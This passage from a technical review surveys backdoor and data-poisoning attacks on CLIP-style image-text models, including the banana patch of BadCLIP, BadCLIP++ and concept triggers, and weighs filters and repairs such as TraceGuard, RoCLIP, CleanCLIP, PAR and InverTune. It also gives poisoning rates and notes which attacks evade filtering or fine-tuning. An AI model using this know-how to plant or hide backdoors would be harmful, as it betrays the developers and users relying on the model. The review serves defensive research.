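With a ResNet-50, the patch result holds at a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, or about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs. Catching 95 percent of the poisoned pairs means removing about 218 of them and 6,400 clean ones, which leaves about a dozen poisoned pairs in the dataset. About one in 30 removed pairs is poisoned, compared with one in 500 in the earlier example of a filter that removed 5 percent of the clean pairs.

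The attack with correct captions puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already mention a banana. With 0.07 percent of the data altered this way, it succeeded 95 percent of the time on the ResNet-50 but only 19 percent of the time on ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 result is direct evidence that a backdoor in a contrastive model does not need false captions. This attack was also the hardest in the table to detect.

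DAO's refinement of SLOF made little difference. On the ResNet-50, their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.0004, and on ViT-B/16 DAO did slightly worse in most tests. For the blended pattern on ViT-B/16, the plain distance to the sixteenth neighbour beat both, with an AUROC of 0.997. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any model on the remaining data. That should work as long as the ResNet-50 learns the trigger, but a trigger that only a transformer learns could get past the filter.

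To test the detector as a defence, they removed the 10 percent of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model on the rest. The success rates of the ordinary patch and the attack on one chosen image both fell from 100 percent to zero. The rate fell from 79 to 9.6 percent for a trigger that imitates a photo filter, and from 75 to 15 percent for the attack with several targets. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less, partly because many of the outliers were useless for training, such as pairs with placeholder images from dead links.

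Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 4 and 11 hours for two older detectors. That time does not include training the first model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours. A developer then has to train again on the cleaned data, so the method roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The detector also worked on CC12M, where its AUROC for the patch was 0.995. The AUROC was lower, at 0.938, on RedCaps, a dataset of captioned pictures from Reddit.

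Detection still worked when the poisoning rate rose to 5 percent, even though a batch of 2,048 then has about 100 poisoned images, far more than the 16 neighbours the detector considers. The triggered images must therefore stand out because they lie further from one another than clean images do from their own neighbours, not only because the batch contains no others. At 10 percent, the AUROC dropped to 0.65, but it recovered to 0.9998 when the detector considered 256 neighbours.

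Huang and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, in which the attacker tries to lower the poisoned images' SLOF scores by adding them to the training loss. The detector did even better than before. But this attack requires control over training, which someone who plants pairs on the web does not have. A more realistic attacker would choose pictures, triggers or captions that keep the poisoned images close to clean ones. The banana patch of *BadCLIP* partly does this. When Chen and colleagues filtered with DAO and trained on what remained, *BadCLIP* still succeeded 11.6 percent of the time, the highest rate among nine attacks, which averaged 3.7 percent.

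### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the original CC3M, with no added poison, and looked through the highest-scoring images. They found the 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03 percent of the dataset, three times the rate at which a planted patch works. A repeated picture with a fixed caption has the same form as a backdoor, with the cake picture as the trigger.

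To find out whether models had learned it, they searched for a pattern that would move any picture's embedding close to that caption's, adjusting both the pattern and a mask that sets how strongly it shows at each point. The search produced the patterns mentioned earlier, which worked 92 percent of the time on their own model and 99 percent on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 model. As a check, they ran the search twice more with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and those patterns worked only 45 and 13 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the cake is a real backdoor.

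The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random noise. The mask also began by showing the whole pattern. The search may therefore have mostly pasted a recognisable cake over each picture, and even an unpoisoned model should match the result with a caption about a cake. The count of 798 also comes from CC3M, while the OpenCLIP model learned from CC12M, so the 99 percent can't be traced to those entries. Retraining without them would be a better test. Still, the detector found a suspicious group of pairs that CC3M's own filters had let through.

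### Looking for joint influence on training

An attacker who knows about a filter can often disguise the feature it checks. Li and colleagues therefore focus on the poisoned pairs' combined influence on training. They argue that an attacker can't disguise this influence without weakening the attack, because a few poisoned pairs have to change the model despite many more clean ones.

Let J measure how strongly the model shows the attacker's target behaviour, and let κ be the smallest increase in J that counts as success. The poisoning rate is ε. The poisoned pairs share one or more patterns z, such as a trigger or a link between two concepts, and Z is the set of these patterns. Each pattern has an influence I(z), which depends on how many of the poisoned pairs contain it and how strongly those pairs push the model towards the target. To a first approximation, the total increase is

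$$
\Delta J = R + \varepsilon\sum_{z\in Z} I(z)
$$

where R covers interactions and errors of approximation. If the attack succeeds and R is too small to account for that alone, at least one pattern must satisfy

$$
I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa-|R|}{\varepsilon\,|Z|}
$$

where |Z| is the number of patterns. The influence of many pairs adds up only if their gradients point in similar directions instead of cancelling out. For a single layer of the network, two gradients align when the layer's inputs are similar and the two pairs push its output the same way. An attacker who makes the poisoned pairs completely unlike one another would therefore lose much of their combined effect.

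This argument shows that a successful attack must have some influence on training, but a defender can't measure I(z) before training the model. TraceGuard instead looks for likely signs of influence in the embeddings of a frozen, public CLIP model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation doesn't guarantee that these signs will be visible. The formula implies that rarer poison needs more influence per pair, about 500 times as much at a rate of 0.01 percent as at 5 percent. Rare poison might therefore be easy to find if the filter could measure influence directly, but some of the signs it uses, such as repeated phrases, become fainter as poison gets rarer.

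### TraceGuard's features and its cut

TraceGuard computes six features for each pair. Neighbour support, which accounts for two of them, tests whether pairs with similar images also have similar captions. In the direction from image to text, it is

$$
\mathrm{support}(i) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_{n_1}) + \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_{n_2}) + \dots + \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_{n_{10}})}{10}
$$

where $t_i$ is the embedding of caption i, and $n_1$ to $n_{10}$ are the ten pairs whose images are most similar to image i. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about basketball, its ten nearest images will mostly have captions about dogs, so its support will be low. The other direction starts from similar captions and compares their images.

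Neighbour disagreement compares two routes through the dataset. One goes from a pair to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, and the other takes these steps in the opposite order. It is high when the routes lead to different pairs. The support gap takes a pair's neighbours in one modality (image or text) and measures how much less similar they are in the other.

The last two features concern the caption's wording. Phrase frequency is the share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common short phrase. Erasure gain is how much neighbour support rises when one phrase is deleted from the caption. If a caption about a dog on a beach also mentions a banana, deleting that mention should make the caption more like those of similar images.

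No single feature works against every attack. At a threshold that removes 5 percent of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement alone caught 90 percent of the poisoned pairs from ShadowCast but only 16 percent of those from *BadCLIP*. Phrase frequency caught every pair from one attack on image search but only 2 percent of those from ShadowCast.

TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings of the whole dataset and counts how many of the five put each pair in their top 10 percent. This count runs from 0 to 5 and averages 0.5 over the dataset. Next, it chooses the ranking whose top pairs score highest on this count, and decides how far down that ranking to cut. For each of several fractions p, from 1 to 70 percent, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Among the cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one that maximises

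$$
p\,(c-2)
$$

Suppose the top 2 percent of pairs have an average count of 4.6, the top 5 percent an average of 4.0, and the top 10 percent an average of 2.8. The contrasts are about 4.2, 3.7 and 2.6, which give values of 0.044, 0.084 and 0.056. TraceGuard would cut at 5 percent, where the value is highest. A smaller cut would miss suspicious pairs, and a larger one would include too many ordinary ones.

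TraceGuard can revise this selection before removing any pairs. If many of the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare in the dataset, it forms an alternative set of all the pairs that contain the phrase, including those below the cut. If one feature drops sharply just below the highest-ranked pairs, it can also form a smaller set. It then removes the qualifying alternative with the highest contrast, or the original selection if none qualifies. On MP-Nav, the attack that swaps similar concepts, this refinement raised poison recall from 5 to 100 percent and cut clean loss from 20 to 4 percent.

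### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations. Eight involve models that match images with text, nine involve models that write text about images, and two come from attacks on image-only training. These are the shares of poisoned pairs removed for the eight matching attacks, and the averages for all 19:

| Attack | CLIPScore recall | Density recall | TraceGuard recall | TraceGuard clean loss |
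|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.4% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.5% |
| One chosen image | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Class-level poisoning | 99.7% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 4.7% |
| *BadCLIP* (the banana patch) | 97.7% | 13.2% | 99.2% | 3.6% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 93.7% | 0% | 91.3% | 4.1% |
| *C^2 ATTACK* (a concept as trigger) | 1.1% | 4.4% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| *BadCLIP++* | 26.3% | 6.3% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Text-guided backdoor in image search | 9.1% | 4.0% | 100% | 5.3% |
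| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 7.4% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

CLIPScore does about as well as TraceGuard on the first five attacks, with a similar clean loss. TraceGuard does better on the last three, where the image and caption seem to agree.

After training on the filtered data, the ASR or its equivalent was at most 1 percent in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10 percent in 17. Two of the 17 provide little evidence about the defence, because those attacks succeeded less than 5 percent of the time without it. The result for the ordinary patch may also be based on very few test images. The reported changes in the patch's success rate are all multiples of either 12.5 or 7.7 percentage points, as they would be with 8 or 13 images.

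A control experiment shows that the choice of pairs to remove matters. Without a filter, *BadCLIP++* succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. Removing as many random pairs as TraceGuard removes left the rate at 88.8 percent. TraceGuard lowered it to 4.2 percent, close to the 5.6 percent left after removing every poisoned pair.

The filter needs no training run on the suspect data. It took 30 to 60 minutes for 100,000 pairs, and three to four hours for the largest dataset, which has about 592,000 pairs. There are no timings for datasets of millions of pairs.

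### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard caught 91.3 percent of the poisoned pairs from *ToxicTextCLIP*, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. CLIPScore caught slightly more, 93.7 percent, and lowered the success rate by 46 points. In a separate control run, the attack succeeded 81 percent of the time without a filter and 79 percent after Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had found. Removing the remaining poisoned pairs too lowered the rate to 1.6 percent. The recall figures are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, of which TraceGuard would have missed about 78. Bansal and colleagues installed a backdoor with 75, so the missed pairs were plausibly enough to sustain the attack.

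In the main test, TraceGuard caught all of the *BadCLIP++* pairs at a poisoning rate of about 0.3 percent. When Li and colleagues varied the rate, it caught none at any of the four rates they tested between 0 and 5 percent, although it removed 10 percent of the data each time. They drew new samples of clean and poisoned pairs for the second experiment, but they do not explain the difference in results.

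TraceGuard's recall also varied sharply in other tests. With a CLIP ResNet-50 as the frozen encoder, it caught all the *BadCLIP++* pairs, but with CLIP's ViT-B/16 it caught 1 percent. When a dataset contained both *BadCLIP++* and the ordinary patch, it caught all the *BadCLIP++* pairs and 5 percent of those with the patch. In two mixtures of four attacks, it caught almost none of the *BadCLIP++* pairs and at least 90 percent of the pairs from the other three attacks. This is probably because TraceGuard removes only one suspicious set, and a small change in the data or the encoder can change which set it chooses. Its average recall of 98.4 percent was measured on 19 datasets with one encoder, so a developer can't assume it will hold elsewhere.

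TraceGuard also removes data when there is no poison. It discarded 5 percent of a clean sample of CC3M and 5 to 10 percent of clean samples of COCO. It discarded 20 percent of a mixture of sources, including 41 percent of the pairs from CC3M but 6 percent of those from COCO's validation set. It removes clean data partly because it starts from the top 1 percent even when no cut has enough contrast. Web datasets also mix sources, so such a filter could remove a large part of one source even without an attack.

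Attackers who know the method get mixed results. TraceGuard still caught every pair from *BadCLIP++* and MP-Nav when the target phrase was reworded in up to eight ways. Altering the images to blend in with their neighbours cut both attacks' success rates to below 10 percent even without a filter, which supports the argument that hiding joint influence weakens an attack. Rewording did help the attack on image search. With eight phrasings, its average success rate was 12 percent before filtering and 29 percent after, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

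The main tests also used a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, which is 30 times the 0.01 percent that can install a patch backdoor. Most of the image-text datasets had only about 100,000 pairs, so 0.01 percent would be ten pairs. Nobody has measured how many poisoned pairs TraceGuard would catch if there were 300 among 3 million. CASCADE has no published results at 0.01 percent either, so Huang and colleagues' density detector is the only one of the three tested at that rate.

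### Why density detection failed in one test and worked in two

The density detector averaged 7.4 percent recall in Li and colleagues' comparison, which seems to contradict the other results. The ordinary patch allows the most direct comparison because all three groups tested it.

| | Huang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2.3 million | about 3.3 million | 100,000 |
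| Poisoning rate | 0.01% | 0.3–0.6% | about 0.5% |
| Encoder used for scoring | trained on the poisoned data | not stated | not stated |
| Poison recall | 95% | 98.2% | 4.8% |
| Clean loss at that recall | 0.3% | not stated | 4.95% |

The threshold can't explain the difference, except perhaps in the three of 19 configurations where the detector removed nothing. If the scores had been as good as in Huang and colleagues' test, a threshold that removes 5 percent of clean pairs should have removed nearly all the poisoned ones. Instead, the detector removed poisoned and clean pairs at the same rate, as random removal would.

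The encoder is a more likely cause. A model that has never learned the trigger should place a photograph of a dog with a small patch near other photographs of dogs. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that adding a trigger moved a picture's embedding much less in a clean model than in a poisoned one. Li and colleagues also measured image density directly in a frozen CLIP model. At a threshold that removed 5 percent of clean pairs, this measure caught only 3 to 7 percent of the poisoned pairs in four of five attacks, again no better than chance.

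They do not say whether they used a frozen model for the density detector in the main comparison. Their setting does not allow a filter to train the victim model first, which suggests that they did. However, they also say that they used the original code where it was available, and the original method starts by training the victim model. If they followed it, the small dataset could be to blame, because a model trained on 100,000 pairs may represent images too poorly for clean ones to form dense groups. The size of the dataset hardly affects the scores directly, since the detector scores images in batches.

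Chen and colleagues also used the original code, and their results agree with those of Huang and colleagues: recall was between 93 and 98 percent for five attacks. Their figures deserve some caution because the paper lists the same 98.16 percent for the patch at four different poisoning rates.

The mix of attacks also lowers Li and colleagues' average. Nine of the 19 configurations poison models that generate text, which the density detector was not designed for. Class-level poisoning should also be difficult for the detector to catch, because an ordinary picture of an aeroplane with a caption about sheep still lies among other aeroplanes. In Li and colleagues' test, it caught 0.4 percent of those pairs. Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 for an attack with the same name, but their threat model puts a trigger on every poisoned image, which would make it a different and easier case.

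A developer using density detection should therefore score the images with a model trained on the suspect data. Skipping that training run would save about 100 processor-hours on CC3M, but the detector would probably miss most of the poison.

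## Training on poisoned data safely and repairing a poisoned model

A filter rarely catches every poisoned pair, and the few dozen it misses may be enough for a backdoor. A developer can then either change the training so that the model doesn't learn false associations from the poisoned pairs that remain, or train as usual and repair the model afterwards. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training data can only repair it.

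### Giving images new captions during training

A model learns the association in a false pair only if the image and the false caption stay together. RoCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman proposed in 2023, separates them on every third pass through the data. It keeps a pool of caption embeddings equal in size to 2 percent of the dataset. On each of those passes, it slightly alters every image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and finds the caption embedding in the pool closest to the image's embedding. It then computes the contrastive loss with that caption in place of the image's own. After each batch, the batch's caption embeddings replace the oldest ones in the pool.

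Re-matching will usually give a clean photograph of a dog a caption about a dog from another pair. It should do the same for a photograph of a dog with a false caption about basketball, provided the model hasn't yet learned the false association. If it has, the nearest caption may well be about basketball, and re-matching will reinforce the poison. The method therefore has to start early, while poisoned pairs still match badly.

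In the other two of every three passes, the model trains on each image with its own caption. The program alters the image, and it swaps words in the caption, deletes them or replaces them with synonyms. These passes are necessary because the nearest caption in the pool often describes the image only roughly.

In tests on a million pairs from CC3M, RoCLIP cut the number of targeted photographs the model misclassified from 15 of 16 to 2, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78 percent to zero. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6 to 6.6 percent, a loss of nearly a third, although Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman describe zero-shot accuracy as on par with ordinary training. Classifiers trained on the image embeddings became more accurate on nine of ten datasets, mainly because RoCLIP trains on altered images.

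Altering the images and captions also provides much of the protection. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, targeted poisoning had a success rate of 75 percent after ordinary training, and the backdoor had a rate of 42 percent. The alterations without re-matching reduced these rates to 12.5 and 0.3 percent, and the pool alone reduced them to 0 and 0.7 percent.

Defending against a heavier attack requires more frequent re-matching. With new captions on every second pass, RoCLIP limited the success rate of targeted poisoning to 12.5 percent, even when 1 percent of the data was poisoned. But zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21 percent, compared with 35 percent for ordinary training.

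### Holding back the pairs that match badly

The same three researchers followed RoCLIP with SafeCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024). SafeCLIP keeps the captions unchanged and selects which pairs to treat as safe. Like RoCLIP, it assumes that poisoned pairs match poorly early in training.

Their own earlier tests show how weak this signal can be in ordinary training. They measured similarities after a single pass and calculated how many clean pairs would be lost if a threshold removed three quarters of the poisoned ones. The threshold would remove 16 percent of the clean pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.005 percent, and 98 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. At the higher rate, many poisoned pairs therefore matched better than nearly all the clean ones.

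SafeCLIP starts by training the two encoders separately. The image encoder learns to give two altered copies of one picture similar embeddings, and the text encoder does the same for captions. This stage never compares an image with a caption, so the model can't learn a poisoned pair's false association. A short round of ordinary contrastive training at a low learning rate then links the encoders. Because similar pictures already have similar embeddings, as do similar captions, clean pairs that resemble many others quickly reach a high image-caption similarity.

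Next, the program models the similarities as a mixture of two bell curves. Pairs that very probably belong to the curve with the higher average similarity form the safe set, and the rest are risky. The model trains on safe pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss. Images from risky pairs train only the image encoder, and their captions train only the text encoder. The program repeats the sorting as training goes on, and the safe set grows. A clean pair mistakenly placed in the risky set still helps train the encoders, whereas a filter would have discarded it.

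In the tests in *BadCLIP++*, SafeCLIP kept the success rate of all 13 attacks, including the paper's own, below 0.4 percent. But the paper calls SafeCLIP almost unusable because its clean accuracy was only 15 to 21 percent, compared with 59 percent for the undefended model. That judgment may be unfair, because SafeCLIP is a method for training from scratch, and ordinary models trained from scratch on CC3M reach only 17 to 19 percent. The undefended model started from OpenAI's weights. If the SafeCLIP model did not, most of the gap comes from the starting point.

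### Matching the parts of an image and a caption

RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption, so it can pick a caption that gets the general subject right and the details wrong. OTCCLIP, the method in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compares the parts instead. It treats an image as a set of features $x_1$ to $x_n$ from different regions, and a caption as a set of features $t_1$ to $t_m$ from its words. The distance between the two sets is the lowest total cost of pairing them off. In its standard form, optimal transport defines this as

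$$
d = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(x_i,t_j)\big)
$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that joins region i to word j. Each region has to give away a weight of 1/n, and each word has to receive 1/m.

Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and a beach, and its caption has the words "dog" and "sand". The dog region has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog", and the beach region has a similarity of 0.7 to "sand". If dissimilarity is 1 minus similarity and both pairs have equal weight, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. Replacing "sand" with "sofa", which has a similarity of 0.1 to the beach region, raises the average to 0.55, so the first caption matches the image better even though both mention the dog.

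OTCCLIP gives each image the caption at the smallest optimal transport distance, then adds similar transport costs to the training loss so that image regions and words also align. It reports better zero-shot accuracy than earlier re-matching methods. Comparing an image with a caption takes more computation, however, because an image with 49 regions and a caption with 20 words require 980 similarities instead of one.

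Semantic Shield, a 2024 method by Ishmam and Thomas, also works on regions. It uses a language model to supply knowledge about the things a caption mentions, and it reduces the encoder's attention to regions that don't fit that knowledge. If the caption mentions bananas, a patch unrelated to them should then have little influence.

### What clean fine-tuning can undo

The simplest repair is to continue training on pairs known to be clean. Yang and colleagues found that this soon removed the false association created by their attack, which redirected searches for sheep to aeroplanes. It hardly worked when Bansal and colleagues tried it on backdoors. After ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M, a backdoor triggered by an ordinary patch still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time, down from 99.9 percent.

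The two cases probably differ because clean pairs about sheep counteract the false ones, while no clean picture contains the trigger. A poisoned model also matches clean pairs about as well as an unpoisoned one, so training on them produces small gradients that leave most of the network unchanged.

Plain fine-tuning works better against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning OpenAI's model. In *BadCLIP++*'s tests, it cut the patch's success rate from 97 to 65 percent, but the backdoor still worked.

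CleanCLIP adds a second objective that never compares images with text. For each image in a batch, the program makes a heavily altered copy, and the image has to be more similar to its own copy than to the copies of the other images. Captions get the same treatment. Writing $\tilde z$ for the embedding of an altered copy, the added loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{SS} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,\tilde z_j^x)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,\tilde z_k^x)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^t,\tilde z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^t,\tilde z_k^t)/\tau)}\right]
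$$

and the total is $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{CLIP}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}$, where the two λs are weights, normally both 1. (A 2026 survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, describes CleanCLIP as giving suspicious pairs less weight. The method has no such step, since it never looks for poisoned pairs.)

With the added loss alone, the attack success rate fell below 1 percent, but clean accuracy dropped from about 19 percent to between 11 and 13 percent because nothing kept the two encoders aligned. With both loss terms, accuracy stayed at 18 to 19 percent, and the attack succeeded 10.5 percent of the time with the patch and 9.8 percent with a pattern blended into the whole image. The average distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, not far from the 0.4 of a clean model.

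Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it, then repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The repair cut the attack's success rate from 94.6 to 17 percent and lowered the model's accuracy from 58.4 to 57 percent.

The amount of clean data matters a good deal for patches. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch on the CC3M model still worked 53 percent of the time. The clean pairs can come from a different dataset. Pairs from COCO or SBU brought the average success rate of four attacks below 10 percent, but accuracy fell by nearly four points.

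But the defender has to know that the pairs are clean. If 300 pairs in a copy of CC3M are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about ten of them.

A developer who needs only an image classifier has an easier option, which is to fine-tune the image encoder on labelled photographs. When Bansal and colleagues did this with ImageNet, the patch stopped working completely, even with as few as 5,000 photographs. But accuracy was just 12 percent with 5,000 photographs and 41 percent with 50,000. The resulting model sorts images into fixed classes, so this method doesn't help anyone who wants to search images with text.

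### Moving the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP's clean pairs contain no trigger, so its success must depend on the altered copies. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) argue in *Perturb and Recover* that CleanCLIP works when the alterations happen to resemble the trigger. The standard alterations include random noise, and so do the patches and blended patterns usually used as triggers. They therefore tried more structured triggers, such as coloured stripes, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked" printed across the picture.

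After CleanCLIP, the striped patch still succeeded 62 percent of the time. Giving more weight to CleanCLIP's added loss made little difference, even when the weight was large enough to harm clean accuracy. Adding stripes to its set of alterations let CleanCLIP remove a blended stripe pattern, but it still failed on the printed word. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add every possible pattern.

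Their own method, PAR, avoids strong alterations. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and pushes the embeddings of clean data away from that copy's embeddings. For images, the distance is

$$
S_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert z_j^x-\hat z_j^x\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x,\hat z_j^x)
$$

where $\hat z_j^x$ is the poisoned model's embedding of the same image. $S_t$ is the equivalent for captions. The loss is

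$$
\mathcal{L}_{PAR} = \mathcal{L}_{CLIP}-\tfrac12\big([S_x\le c]\,S_x+[S_t\le c]\,S_t\big)
$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition in it is true and 0 otherwise. Lowering this loss increases both distances until they pass the threshold c. After that only the ordinary contrastive loss remains, and training on clean pairs restores the model's accuracy. Nothing in the clean data restores the link between trigger and target.

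Moving the embeddings far from their original positions doesn't guarantee a repair. If both encoders rotated all their embeddings in the same way, every image-text similarity would stay the same, including those that make up the backdoor. The evidence for PAR is therefore empirical. It cut the ordinary patch's success rate to 6.3 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for CleanCLIP, and stopped the blended noise pattern from working completely. The printed word still worked 18 percent of the time after PAR, compared with 42 percent after CleanCLIP. Clean accuracy fell from about 57 to 53 percent with either method.

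PAR also works with synthetic pairs from a text-to-image model, so defenders don't need to find clean data. Singh and colleagues tested PAR on CLIP and on SigLIP, which uses a newer loss. Researchers have therefore planted backdoors in models with that loss by fine-tuning, though apparently not by training them from scratch.

### Reconstructing the trigger first

A defender who knew the trigger and its target could repair the model much more precisely. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer both from the model.

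InverTune finds the attacker's target class by searching for a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, into any wrong class. A backdoored model's errors concentrate on the target, because the backdoor has made that the easiest mistake to provoke, while a clean model's errors spread over many classes. InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of the predictions grows most when the pattern is added.

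In an example with mushrooms as the target, triggered pictures of other things had similarities of 0.23 to 0.24 to the mushroom text, but only 0.08 to 0.14 to their own descriptions. Pictures with the pattern found by the search had similarities of 0.21 to 0.22 to the mushroom text, although the search used no information about mushrooms. The pattern led to the same mistake as the trigger, even though the image encoder did not represent the two similarly.

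The second step reconstructs a trigger for that target. A reconstructed picture is

$$
\tilde x = m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x
$$

where t is a pattern, m is a mask that sets how strongly it shows at each point, and ⊙ multiplies point by point. The program adjusts t and m until the picture matches the target text. Other terms in its loss keep the mask small and stop the picture and its embedding from changing more than necessary.

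In its last step, InverTune finds the layers whose activity changes unusually strongly when the reconstructed trigger appears, then the most sensitive group of neurons within them. It trains only those neurons to behave the same with and without the trigger, while keeping the similarities between clean images and their texts close to what they were. This takes 200 training steps.

Sun and colleagues tested the repair against six attacks on OpenAI's CLIP. Afterward, no attack succeeded more than about 1 percent of the time on ImageNet, and clean accuracy was between 53.5 and 56.1 percent. The success rate of *BadCLIP* fell from 98.4 to 0.5 percent, whereas PAR left it at 17.8 percent in the same tests. However, the repair depends on reconstructing a trigger, and targeted poisoning of a single photograph and class-level poisoning don't use one.

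This kind of search can also test whether a finished model has a backdoor. DECREE does this for image encoders, treating an unusually small trigger as a sign of poisoning. In tests reported in *BadCLIP++*, it flagged 80 percent of models with an ordinary patch backdoor and no clean ones, but only 30 percent of those poisoned with *BadCLIP* and 10 percent of those poisoned with *BadCLIP++*. For text encoders, *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a trigger word draws most of the encoder's attention and makes its representations of all the words in a sentence nearly alike. Its detector searches for an artificial word with this effect. On 3,600 models, it reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed backdoors and false alarms, of 89.9 percent, and a scan took about five minutes on one graphics card. It also found such words in OpenAI's CLIP, where nobody is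 known to have planted any, so the detector needs an extra check to tell accidental backdoors from deliberate ones.

### Comparing the defences on nine attacks

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared six defences against nine attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50. The defences include *CleanerCLIP* (2024), a successor to CleanCLIP that makes more targeted changes to the meaning of captions. The last two rows of the table show filters applied before training.

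| Defence | Average ASR | ASR of *BadCLIP* | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 19.7% | 89.6% | 54.3% |
| RoCLIP | 7.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| CleanerCLIP | 6.5% | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| InverTune | 0.5% | 0.5% | 55.9% |
| Density detector (DAO) | 3.7% | 11.6% | 56.1% |
| CASCADE | 0.1% | 0.3% | 58.2% |

One attack has a large effect on the averages. Without *BadCLIP*, CleanCLIP's average would be 11 percent and RoCLIP's about 2 percent.

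Much of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with removing backdoors. *BadCLIP++* reports that ordinary fine-tuning reduced an unpoisoned CLIP's accuracy from 59.7 to 55.4 percent, so fine-tuning OpenAI's model on a smaller dataset evidently lowers accuracy by about four points on its own. Bansal and colleagues lost less than two points, so the loss also depends on the settings.

These results call for caution, partly because Chen and colleagues designed the winning defence, CASCADE. More seriously, they say they reran all the defences under the same settings, yet at least ten of the success rates match earlier papers to two decimal places. Four of the rates for InverTune are identical to those reported by Sun and colleagues, who used a different target class and a lower poisoning rate. Three of the rates for RoCLIP match results from its small experiments with 100,000 pairs, but models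 trained from scratch on so little data could not have reached the accuracies of 42 to 49 percent reported alongside them. Three of the results for CleanCLIP match those in *BadCLIP++* in both success rate and accuracy. Most likely, some of the numbers come from earlier papers, in which case this is not a controlled comparison.

Other groups' results for the same combinations show how much depends on who runs the test. These are the success rates left after each defence:

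| Defence and attack | Original paper | Chen and colleagues | *BadCLIP++* | Singh and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, ordinary patch | 10–17% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| CleanCLIP, blended pattern | 9.8% | 18.4% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 52.4% |
| CleanCLIP, *BadCLIP* | – | 89.6% | 89.6% | – | 75.2% |
| RoCLIP, ordinary patch | 0% | 2.4% | 91.1% | 75.1% | – |
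| RoCLIP, blended pattern | 0.3% | 0.3% | 88.8% | 1.5% | – |
| CleanerCLIP, ordinary patch | – | 0.5% | 38.8% | – | 3.9% |
| CleanerCLIP, *BadCLIP* | – | 17.9% | 1.6% | – | 21.2% |

CleanCLIP's results on the ordinary patch agree fairly well across studies, and everyone who tried it on *BadCLIP* found that it failed. Sun and colleagues, a rival group, also came close to PAR's original result on the ordinary patch, reporting 6.0 percent compared with 6.3 percent.

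The reported results for RoCLIP vary too much to average. Its designers trained models from scratch, while *BadCLIP++* and Singh and colleagues started from OpenAI's model. Clean accuracy with RoCLIP stayed near 58 percent in *BadCLIP++* but was 45 percent in Chen and colleagues' table, so the two papers may have applied it at very different strengths. InverTune has the best reported results of the repair methods, but the only results from other researchers are in Chen and colleagues' table, and four of those look copied.

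### A backdoor built to survive repair

In its tables, *BadCLIP++* reports attack success rates of 96.3 percent after CleanerCLIP, 97.1 percent with RoCLIP and 0.4 percent with SafeCLIP, which contradicts its abstract's claim of more than 99.9 percent under nineteen defences. Most of the other results support the weaker claim that the backdoor is very hard to remove by fine-tuning. After CleanCLIP, it still worked 99.98 percent of the time.

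That figure requires the attacker to control the training. When the attacker could only supply the poisoned data, the success rate fell from 98.9 to 81.1 percent after CleanCLIP, and to 93.4 percent after plain fine-tuning. The attack was still far more persistent than one using an ordinary patch, so victims who train on the data themselves are not safe either.

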